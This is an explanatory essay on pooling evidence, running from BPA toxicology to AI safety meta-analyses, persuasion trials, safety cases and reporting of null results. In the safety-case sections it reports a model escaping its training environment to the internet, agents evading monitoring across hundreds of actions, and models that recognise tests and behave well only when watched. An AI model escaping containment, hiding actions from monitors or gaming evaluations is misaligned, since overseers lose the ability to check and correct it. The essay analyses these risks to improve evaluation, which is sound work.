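| EFSA, 2015 (temporary) | 4,000 nanograms |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 nanograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms |

For a person weighing 60 kilograms, EFSA's latest limit is 12 billionths of a gram a day.

Most of the gap between EFSA and the BfR comes from disagreement over which changes in an animal count as harm. EFSA chose the most sensitive effect that it considered likely, a rise in the share of immune cells called Th17 cells in the spleens of mice. These cells take part in inflammation and in some autoimmune diseases. EFSA estimated a human-equivalent dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram for this effect and divided it by 50 to get 0.16, which rounds to 0.2.

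The BfR did not accept that more of these cells in a mouse means illness in a person. It based its limit on lower sperm counts in animals, which are more plainly harmful in themselves and appear at higher doses. Pooling the studies differently could not have settled this, because both bodies could agree on every measurement in the mice and still set limits 1,000 times apart.

EFSA's choice is more protective, and it makes sense if early biological changes tend to come before disease. But sensitive instruments will find some change at almost any dose, so a regulator that treats each change as harmful may end up restricting nearly everything. The BfR's choice avoids this problem but could miss a real harm whose later stages nobody has yet studied.

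The FDA and EFSA also disagree because EFSA considered more than 800 studies published since 2013, many of which came too late for the FDA's review. The agencies also differ on which studies to trust. The FDA relied heavily on large rodent studies that followed standard regulatory protocols and found no adverse effect at 5 million nanograms per kilogram a day. Dividing that dose by the customary factor of 100 gives 50,000 nanograms, which was EFSA's own limit in 2006. University researchers had reported effects at far lower doses. Their studies were often smaller and didn't follow the standard protocols, but they measured changes that those protocols don't cover. Reviewers who give more weight to sensitive measurements than to standardised methods will therefore tend to find BPA more dangerous.

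American agencies tried to resolve this through a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, in which government scientists ran a large standard study on rats and sent tissue from the same colony to university laboratories. In 2018, the government's part of the study found more mammary tumours in one group of rats on the lowest dose, but not in those on higher doses. The FDA saw no convincing pattern and said that its initial review supported the safety of the uses it had authorised. If harm must grow with the dose, the tumours were probably due to chance. But some university scientists replied that hormone-like chemicals can have effects at low doses that disappear at high ones, in which case the tumours may have been a warning.

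The European Union followed EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food.

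## Combining AI safety evaluations in reviews and safety cases

Some methods from medicine and toxicology are hard to apply to AI models, which developers replace within months. Two studies of "ChatGPT" may have tested very different systems. Bisphenol A, by contrast, is the same chemical in every study, so reviewers can compare old experiments with new ones.

The early steps of a systematic review carry over well to AI studies. Reviewers can write a protocol, search widely and judge each study's risk of bias, much as they would for drug trials. They can also use GRADE's idea of indirectness, which they will often need because most published evidence concerns older models than the one a reader wants to know about.

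Averaging the results is harder to justify, partly because systematic reviews are slow. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a review often takes more than 1,000 hours of work and can take over a year. By then, developers will usually have replaced the models it covers.

Studies also reuse the same prompts. Suppose ten papers each test the same model on AdvBench's 520 prompts and find no harmful answers. Pooling the results gives 5,200 trials and an upper bound of 0.06 percent on the rate of harmful answers. But if the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the ten papers contain no more information than one of them, and the bound is still 0.57 percent. A standard meta-analysis has the same problem, because it assumes the random errors of different studies are independent.

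Standard errors are also often missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles that found only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers can calculate a rough standard error from a pass rate and the number of prompts, but it will be too small if many prompts came from the same templates.

Finally, developers hold much of the data. The rosiglitazone reviewers obtained patient records from the manufacturer and found heart attacks that were missing from its summaries. The equivalent for an AI model would be complete transcripts of the developer's tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out that developers typically decide internally which benchmarks to report and how to combine the scores. The usual statistical checks for publication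 bias look for a pattern across many studies, so they won't reveal what a developer left out of a system card.

### Reviews that don't calculate an average

*EvalSafetyGap* covers 373 studies of how a model's benchmark or safety scores can improve while the quality they are supposed to measure does not. Ulurmak and Kurban decided that the studies' benchmarks, attackers and judges differed too much for a pooled estimate to be meaningful. Instead, they asked whether several studies had found the same problem under comparable conditions, whether later work had contradicted it, and which differences in method could explain any disagreement.

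They recorded each attack result together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a paper omitted these details, they kept only a narrower claim in words. This seems right, because an attack's success rate, like a toxicity score, depends heavily on the number of tries. Without that number, a reviewer can't tell whether an attack succeeded because it was strong or because it was tried many times.

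Ulurmak and Kurban also labelled their confidence in each study as high, moderate or low. The labels resemble GRADE ratings, but GRADE rates all the evidence on one outcome, while these labels rate single studies, largely by whether they were peer reviewed and described their methods in detail. A conclusion can still be uncertain when every study behind it is labelled "high", for example if the studies disagree. Ulurmak and Kurban call the labels comparative aids rather than formal grades of certainty.

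They kept developers' documents separate from the 373 studies. In their view, a system card can be an authoritative source on which procedure a developer says it followed, but it isn't independent evidence that the model is safer than a competitor's.

The International AI Safety Report, in which a large panel of experts summarises the research for governments, also combines findings in words. It gives no pooled estimate that readers could recalculate, so they depend more on the panel's judgement.

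*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, by Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, surveyed what researchers had tested. From 25,156 records, the review kept 247 studies, of which 211 gave usable numbers. Accuracy was the most common subject, with 143 studies, while two studies covered privacy and none covered security. The average accuracy score was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a hospital can't use that score to judge whether a chatbot will leak its patients' records.

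Even these counts may be too high. Matsuoka and colleagues sorted studies by the terms the studies used, and their list of terms for "fairness and inclusiveness" included "concise" and "comprehensive". A study that rated whether answers were concise could therefore count towards fairness, the second most common category with 93 studies. A language model helped with the sorting. In an automated check, its categories matched the type of measurement 98.9 percent of the time, but no additional people checked them. The automated check is good evidence that the model applied the rules consistently, but it did not test whether the rules were good.

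Matsuoka and colleagues searched the literature in January 2025 but didn't register their review until June 2026, so their evidence was at least 17 months old when they published. Registering so late also couldn't stop them from changing their plans after seeing the data.

### A common scale for different risks

Another approach is to put many benchmarks on one scale. Emmerson and colleagues tried this for the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The law requires developers of the riskiest models to test them but doesn't specify which tests provide useful evidence.

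Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. They changed the wording or framing of each item in four ways and also placed it inside a simulated work task. They left the original version out of the final score because models might have seen it in training. Their website shows each model's average score across these versions and a worst-case score that counts only the lowest result for each item.

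Switching from average to worst case lowers the scores by 14 to 37 points, but much of this drop could occur even if wording made no difference. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90 percent of the time, at random, to each of five versions. Its average score is 90, but it answers all five versions safely only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 31 points lower. To measure the effect of wording, testers would have to compare five different versions with five repeats of the same version. The worst-case score is still useful as an estimate of what somebody who keeps trying will get.

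In a blind check, a human rater judged that 83 percent of a sample of changed items still tested the original harm. The share was lowest for items on manipulation.

Visitors can also choose how much a model's general capability should count against it. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight on capability, the combined score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. Suppose a capable model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, and a weaker model has scores of 60 and 20. The capable model leads by 80 to 60 when capability has no weight, but trails by 63 to 69 when w is one half. The data can't determine the right weight, so it is useful that the website lets visitors see how much the results depend on it.

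People may still read too much into the score. In a survey of 21 users, 20 agreed they understood what the score represented, but only 10 agreed they understood what it did not represent. Emmerson and colleagues say the scores do not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance.

### Pooling studies of persuasion

Researchers have compared AI and human persuaders often enough to attempt a meta-analysis. The comparison matters for safety because someone could use a persuasive model to manipulate people.

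Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found seven suitable studies with 17,422 participants. They converted the studies' 12 estimates to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. Here, a positive value means that AI was more persuasive.

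The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.048 to 0.093, which suggests that AI and people are about equally persuasive on average. The narrow interval describes only that average, and heterogeneity accounted for 76 percent of the variation among the estimates (I²). If all 12 estimates were equally precise, the prediction interval would be about −0.23 to 0.27, so AI could be clearly less or clearly more persuasive than people in a new setting.

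Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the model, the format and the topic could explain the differences. Each explained little by itself. Together they explained 82 percent of the variation between studies, but the formula combining them had six coefficients and only 12 estimates to fit, which makes a close fit easy to get. The formula also implied that models of the GPT-3 generation were more persuasive than GPT-4 models under the same conditions, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the formula may fit chance patterns in the data.

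Taherinezhad and colleagues then gave the same topic to a system of AI agents that searches for studies, extracts the numbers and runs the meta-analysis. It found a pooled g of 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226) and even more heterogeneity (I² of 88 percent). The system used five of the original seven studies and added three. One of the three didn't belong, because it measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them. The question was also broader, since it allowed comparisons with any control message that didn't come from a language model.

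Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two results similar because they differ by 0.12, which is within their limit of 0.20. That limit is too lenient here, because any estimate between −0.18 and 0.22 would match the original, whether it favoured people or AI. Readers would conclude from the first meta-analysis alone that researchers had found no difference, and from the second alone that AI was more persuasive. The second isn't an independent check, because two of the three people behind the first also worked on it.

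Automation could still keep reviews from going out of date before they are published. The mistakes in this case were mostly in finding and selecting studies, and a person could check those steps fairly quickly.

### An average near zero and a large effect

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer advantage for AI. The researchers, most of them at AISI or the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

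| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| The same coached debaters, with AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
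| All human persuaders, 5 to 10 months later | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

These results are compatible with a pooled average near zero, because the average covers many settings and AI can have a large advantage in one of them. If we assume that people's ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the advantage over elite debaters would be a g of about 0.15. This is above the interval for the average in the first meta-analysis, but well inside the rough prediction interval.

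The settings differ in ways that could matter. Seven of the 12 estimates in the first meta-analysis came from single written messages, and its newest model was Claude 3.7. Hackenburg and colleagues used later models in live conversations, where AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

Limiting the AI to roughly human speed and length removed its advantage over the coached debaters. A reviewer who pooled that result with the result for unrestricted AI would get an advantage of about 2 points, which isn't accurate for either condition. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This suggests that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims,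 though longer messages could also persuade people in other ways.

The immediate effects are the better measure for a reader concerned about a vote tomorrow, and the 1.5 points for one concerned about lasting changes in opinion. A null result for single messages is weak evidence about a chatbot that argues with someone for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also studied paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the advantage could be smaller among people who wouldn't choose to have such a conversation.

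In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no difference in a new donation decision, but the interval ran from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more, so a small lasting advantage is still possible.

### What a safety case contains

A developer may need both a persuasion trial and a hacking test to decide whether a model is safe, but it can't average their results. A safety case combines these different kinds of evidence in an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes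 that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

The argument starts with a main claim, such as "continuing to train this model poses no unacceptable risk". Sub-claims together support it, each backed by evidence. A good case also lists defeaters, which are reasons the evidence could be wrong or might not support the claim. Its writers then have to answer each defeater or admit that it remains open.

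OpenAI proposed guidelines for such cases on 29 September 2026, while it had paused training of its most capable models because one had reached the internet. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: training the model to act as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, not the model's later use. A case that follows them might look like this.

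| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward misbehaviour | People and AI agents have checked the training data, and graders penalise cheating | The graders fail to recognise one kind of cheating and reward it |
| The model can't leave its test environment | Other models have tried to break out and failed | The environment depends on software with an undiscovered flaw |
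| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour in time | The monitor raised an alarm in staged attacks | A model can hide its actions from the monitor |

OpenAI has already encountered versions of two of these defeaters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, while testing the company's defences, found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

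How much a failed sub-claim matters depends on the argument. If the model is safe only when all three sub-claims are true, and each has a 10 percent chance of being false, the case has a 27 percent chance of failing. If any one of them is enough to prevent harm, the chance is 0.1 percent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second kind of argument, which relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. Both percentages assume that the sub-claims fail independently, but a model skilled enough to break out of its environment may also be able to fool the monitor.

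### Three clean results with one weakness

Different pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would sabotage its work, and the model passes a benchmark, a red-teaming campaign and an automated audit. Suppose also that each procedure misses a dangerous model about 20 percent of the time, and that a safe model always passes. If the misses are independent, a dangerous model passes all three about 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³).

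Now suppose the misses have a common cause. There is a 15 percent chance that a dangerous model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. Otherwise, each procedure independently misses it 6 percent of the time. Any single procedure still misses a dangerous model about 20 percent of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06 = 0.201), but the model passes all three about 15 percent of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06³ ≈ 0.1502).

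| Result | Probability if the model is dangerous | Chance that it is dangerous, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One clean result | 20% | 17% |
| Three clean results, independent misses | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Three clean results, shared weakness | 15% | 13% |

The second and third clean results lower the chance of danger only from 17 to 13 percent. A hundred more tests with the same weakness would leave it at 13 percent. But one clean result from a method that also misses 20 percent of dangerous models, but works equally well on models that recognise tests, would lower it to about 3 percent. A developer with three clean behavioural tests should therefore seek a different kind of evidence, such as a search of records from real use.

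These probabilities are invented, and developers seldom know the real ones. They can still look for shared weaknesses by checking which evidence each defeater would undermine. For example, three studies may all use the same benchmark, use the same language model as a judge, or depend on data that the developer selected. If one defeater would undermine all the evidence for a sub-claim, developers should count that evidence as little more than one result.

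### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want to reach its conclusion. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to look for evidence that it is safe, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look stronger. Confirmation bias can also affect the list of defeaters, because people are bad at imagining how their own plans could fail.

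Developers can reduce this bias by writing down the required evidence before they run the tests, as reviewers do in a protocol. They can also pay outsiders to attack the case. Apollo Research's assessment of whether OpenAI's models subvert oversight is partly an attempt at this, since OpenAI says its outside assessments complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

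Even outside assessors have no standard way to decide how much a red-teaming campaign that found no problems should count against a worrying result from monitoring. As with GRADE, careful people can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

A partial reply is that the alternatives have this problem too. For a single safety score, the designer has to choose the weights. In a safety case, readers can at least find the step they disagree with. Writers can also remove each piece of evidence in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds, as reviewers do with the studies in a meta-analysis. If the whole case depends on one red-teaming campaign, everyone should know that. People still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

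Safety cases also go out of date, especially during a training run, because training keeps changing the model. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem by recommending live monitoring that automatically pauses a run before misbehaviour leads to harm. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. OpenAI's *Research and releases* adds that the guidelines cover incident investigations, which could reveal defeaters nobody had listed.

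OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It resumed training on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that even the full version of the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice.

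## How gaps in the evidence are reported

People who write or challenge a safety case need to know which evidence is missing, but the phrase "no evidence of harm" can hide at least five different gaps.

| Gap | Example | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for the harm | None of the tests required for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy | That nobody tested for it |
| Testers didn't report the result | Anthropic sampled 1,640 responses from Claude 2 but didn't publish how many were harmful | The result, or the reason for withholding it |
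| The test had too little power | AISI ran five of its seven models only about nine times each | The upper bound on the harm rate |
| The test conditions differ from those of use | The eight-week laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 | The model version, safeguards and settings |
| Tests conflict | Three models resisted every attack on InjecAgent and almost none on AgentDojo | Both results, and the likely reasons |

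A developer that can't tell these gaps apart may try to close the wrong one. For example, running more of the same kinds of prompts helps when a test has too little statistical power, but not when none of the prompts cover the harm.

### How medicine reports what is missing

Some reviewers draw evidence-gap maps, grids that usually have treatments in the rows and outcomes in the columns. Each cell shows how many studies exist, so an empty cell marks a question that nobody has studied. A map for AI could have harms in the rows and kinds of evidence in the columns. Matsuoka and colleagues' survey of health-care studies resembles one column of such a map, with a full cell for accuracy and an empty one for security. A full cell is less informative than an empty one, because the studies in it may all be too small or may contradict one another.

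Reviewers sometimes search for studies and find none that qualify. Cochrane publishes the resulting "empty reviews", and *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) counted 376 of them in August 2010, or 8.7 percent of Cochrane's active reviews. An empty review lets readers distinguish "we searched and found nothing" from "nobody has searched". But very strict criteria can also produce an empty review, so readers should check which studies the reviewers excluded.

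Empty reviews seem to be rarer outside Cochrane. Among reviews from 2014, *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* found that 7 percent of Cochrane's were empty, compared with 1 percent of those by researchers outside Cochrane and the UK's health technology assessment programme. These percentages represent only three and four empty reviews. If the difference is real, it may be because other researchers abandon a review when they find no eligible studies, which would hide the gap.

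Medicine also has rules for reporting harms in single trials. Under an extension to CONSORT, a widely used checklist for trial reports, researchers should explain how they looked for side effects and give the numbers for each group. The method matters because patients mention more side effects when doctors ask about specific symptoms than when patients have to raise them. AI testers can also miss harms they don't specifically look for, as AISI's hacking runs showed.

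### Standard wording for uncertain findings

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives reviewers standard sentences that combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane has adopted this approach, according to *There is life beyond the statistical significance*. The table applies some of these sentences to a possible harm.

| Certainty | If the estimate shows a moderate increase | If the estimate is close to no effect |
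|---|---|---|
| High | X increases the harm | X results in little to no difference in the harm |
| Moderate | X probably increases the harm | X probably results in little to no difference in the harm |
| Low | X may increase the harm | X may result in little to no difference in the harm |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on the harm | The same sentence |

Santesso and colleagues tested drafts in workshops and in a survey of 110 people. They dropped "appears" as a word for low certainty after half the respondents rejected it, some because it sounded supernatural. They kept "may", although some respondents pointed out readers could take it to mean "may or may not". Most respondents were specialists in review methods and only 13 percent described themselves as readers of reviews, so the survey is weak evidence that the public understands the sentences as intended.

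Cochrane EPOC's *Reporting the effects of an intervention in EPOC reviews* (2018), written for reviewers of health services, requires reviewers to list every outcome they planned to study, even if they found no data on it. They write "was not measured/reported in the included studies" when studies exist but omit the outcome, and "no studies were found" when there are none. They should never write "no effect", because no study can rule out every effect.

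Before using this wording, reviewers have to decide, preferably in their protocol, how large an effect would matter. Cochrane EPOC recommends setting this threshold as an absolute difference, because a large relative change can be trivial when the original risk is low. If a confidence interval extends well past the threshold, reviewers lower the certainty rating and use weaker wording.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) quote a typical "no evidence of harm" sentence from Meta, which wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" with Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model. They call this vague. A reader who has only that sentence can't tell how certain the evidence is, and so can't choose a row of the table.

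Suppose Meta had run a trial with the same results as the eight-week laboratory trial, where the difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. If reviewers had decided that a rise of five points would matter, they might rate the certainty as low, because the interval passes that threshold and novices working with harmless materials are an indirect test of malicious actors. Meta's sentence would then become:

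"Access to the model may make little to no difference to how many novices complete laboratory work of this kind (low-certainty evidence). However, the 95 percent confidence interval includes an increase in the completion rate of up to about seven percentage points. We did not test people with laboratory experience."

This statement is longer and less reassuring than the original, but a reader can see what kind of study would change it. If Meta had instead relied on a few informal attempts by its staff, the right statement would be "the evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the model on malicious actors' abilities".

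### What AI evaluation reports leave out

Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents found exact counts of both harmful cases and trials for only one outcome, presumably Claude 2's harm rate per prompt. Kaur plans to publish a full audit separately, so the number of such outcomes could change.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied reporting on a much larger scale in *Evaluation Cards*. They built a public website that collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering general ability as well as safety, and marks what each report omits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The missing setting was most often the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Records of agent tests always lacked the evaluation plan and the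 limits on the run.

On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7 percent of the fields they looked for, or three of 28. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because much of the documentation comes from automatically generated summaries. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a summary, so the median benchmark lacks one. Some of the missing information may be in papers the system hadn't processed. The schema also includes a field for a preregistration link, but no benchmark in the collection had one.

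Conflicting results are hard to find in this record because 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Even so, a reader of a single score has little reason to assume that a second tester would get the same one.

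*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how complete developers' own documents are. The researchers used language models to score the documentation of 50 models against 23 topics, with extra weight on safety. Some leading companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 percent, while most developers scored below 60 percent. The documents lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, followed by hallucinations and child safety. This ranking depends partly on the weights, because missing information loses more points on topics with higher weights. The score measures only whether a topic is covered, so a company could score well by reporting weak tests on every topic.

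A complete system card may still describe a different model from the one people are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models online. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety document.

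Developers can change a model's instructions or filters, and sometimes replace the model itself, without changing its name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" kept its name through ten documented releases in 19 months. Outsiders could try to detect such changes by running their own tests, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can check later whether anything has changed. Abraham and Bucknall cite this as evidence that a better system is practical.

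xAI shows how much a completeness score depends on the question. It was among the best companies in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, but earned only 41 percent of the available points from Abraham and Bucknall, who asked mainly whether outsiders could track changes to a model. One person did that scoring and a co-author checked the evidence for it.

### Results with and without safeguards

Test conditions also include whether the safeguards were on. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because the two tests measure different things. Testing without safeguards measures what someone could do with the model after getting past them or stealing the weights, while testing with them measures whether they work. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, most companies reported only one of the two results.

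They illustrated the argument with four models that are now old. They estimated capability with multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry, which were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic harmful requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
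| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

If somebody found a jailbreak that worked on both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 would probably be more dangerous, because it scored higher in chemistry. The last column alone makes the two models look equally safe. Similarly, o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous if only the first column is reported, although o1 refused far more often. Bowen and colleagues didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry scores as a stand-in for testing those versions. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept.

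*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, similarly criticizes developers that report results only from tests with safeguards on. A model tested this way may appear less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a jailbreak.

### A template for reporting a null result

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, to be completed before a null result goes into a safety case. Kaur thinks laboratories already have the data. That is probably true of the counts and settings, but some entries would take new work, such as how often a procedure wrongly finds harm in an acceptable model.

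Even a shorter version would be a large improvement on most system cards. Here is one for an invented test of whether a model writes code that steals passwords.

| Entry | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Conditions | One fixed model version, normal safeguards on, single prompts in English, no tools, temperature 1 |
| Trial unit | One prompt with one answer |
| Number of trials (n) | 600 prompts, in 60 families of 10 similar prompts |
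| Events | 0 answers that the judge graded as harmful |
| Upper bound (95%) | 0.50% if the prompts are independent, 0.71% if results within a family have a correlation of 0.1 |
| Positive control | The judge caught 90 of 100 harmful answers that the testers had planted |
| Not tested | Long conversations, other languages, the model without safeguards |

The first upper bound uses the exact formula for independent trials, and the second uses the beta-binomial model. Because the judge missed a tenth of the planted answers, the testers should also divide the bound by 0.9, which raises it to about 0.8 percent. They might then write:

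"Our judge graded none of the model's answers to 600 requests for password-stealing code as harmful. Allowing for similarities among the prompts and mistakes by the judge, we estimate with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate on such requests is below about 0.8 percent. We tested single English prompts with safeguards on."

A reader can now work out what the test could have missed. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 600 independent prompts would still give a clean result 55 percent of the time. The reader can also see that the planted answers tested only the judge. Testing whether the prompts could bring out harmful code would require a control model trained to write it.

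For very rare harms, Kaur wants developers to state that no feasible number of clean results could be enough, and to name the other evidence they rely on. That seems better than a table of zeros, which readers could easily mistake for reassurance.

### Results that developers withhold

A developer can mislead readers with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it runs five independent tests of 200 prompts each and publishes only the cleanest. A clean test, meaning one with no harmful responses, gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the harm rate. If the true rate were 1.5 percent, a single test would come back clean about 5 percent of the time, but at least one of the five would come back clean about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The published bound therefore has a confidence level of only about 77 percent. Readers could correct for this if the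 developer stated how many tests it had run.

Selection can also make models look worse than they are. Researchers who invent attacks have a reason to publish the ones that work, while developers have a reason to publish the tests their models pass. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that neither set of reports is a complete, unbiased record. They add that researchers can run more kinds of attack on open-weight models, so a longer list of known failures may only mean that a model was easier to test.

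Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of a biological test could include the questions, the correct answers and the prompts that got past the safeguards, which together might help an attacker. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. Companies want to protect trade secrets too, but this is a weaker reason to keep a safety finding from the public.

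These reasons are hard to separate in practice. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described negotiations in October 2026 in which Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources, sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text.

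Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood Research said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, their report on the Hugging Face attack left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected their drafting and redaction decisions. Readers can't measure that effect from the published report.

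*Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to remove from the public version. That version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. Readers could then at least distinguish a withheld result from a test that was never run.

Most of the entries for a null result are numbers, so they are safe to publish. Without naming the pathogen or the step, a developer could report that experts made 40 independent attempts to get help with one step in producing a biological weapon, that none succeeded, and that the upper bound on the success rate is 7.2 percent. An outside evaluator could check the tasks in private and confirm that the same procedure worked on a positive control. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash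 of the test materials, a code that reveals nothing useful about them but would no longer match if anyone altered them.

A result that isn't clean is harder to publish safely, since attackers who see a success rate of 20 percent will know that it is worth trying again. The developer could give the exact figure to a government agency and tell the public only whether it exceeds a threshold set in advance. Bowen and colleagues treat this kind of disclosure as the minimum and would prefer raw scores. The developer should commit to a format before testing. If it publishes exact bounds for clean results and only a vague statement for the rest, attackers will soon learn that a vague statement means the result wasn't clean.

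## How strong a clean result must be to justify release

Even with a complete report of a null result, the developer must still decide whether to release the model. An upper bound of 0.8 percent on the rate of harm might be low enough if the harm is a rude reply, but far too high if it is working advice on making a nerve agent. The decision also depends on how likely it seemed before testing that the model was unsafe, how bad each possible mistake would be, and what the developer could do instead of releasing the model to everyone.

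### A rule for release

A developer can err by releasing an unsafe model or by delaying a safe one. Let L be the loss from the first error divided by the loss from the second, and let P be the probability, after testing, that the model is unsafe. If delaying a safe model counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is P × L from releasing and 1 − P from delaying. Releasing has the lower expected loss when P × L is less than 1 − P, which means that P/(1 − P), the odds that the model is unsafe, must be below 1/L.

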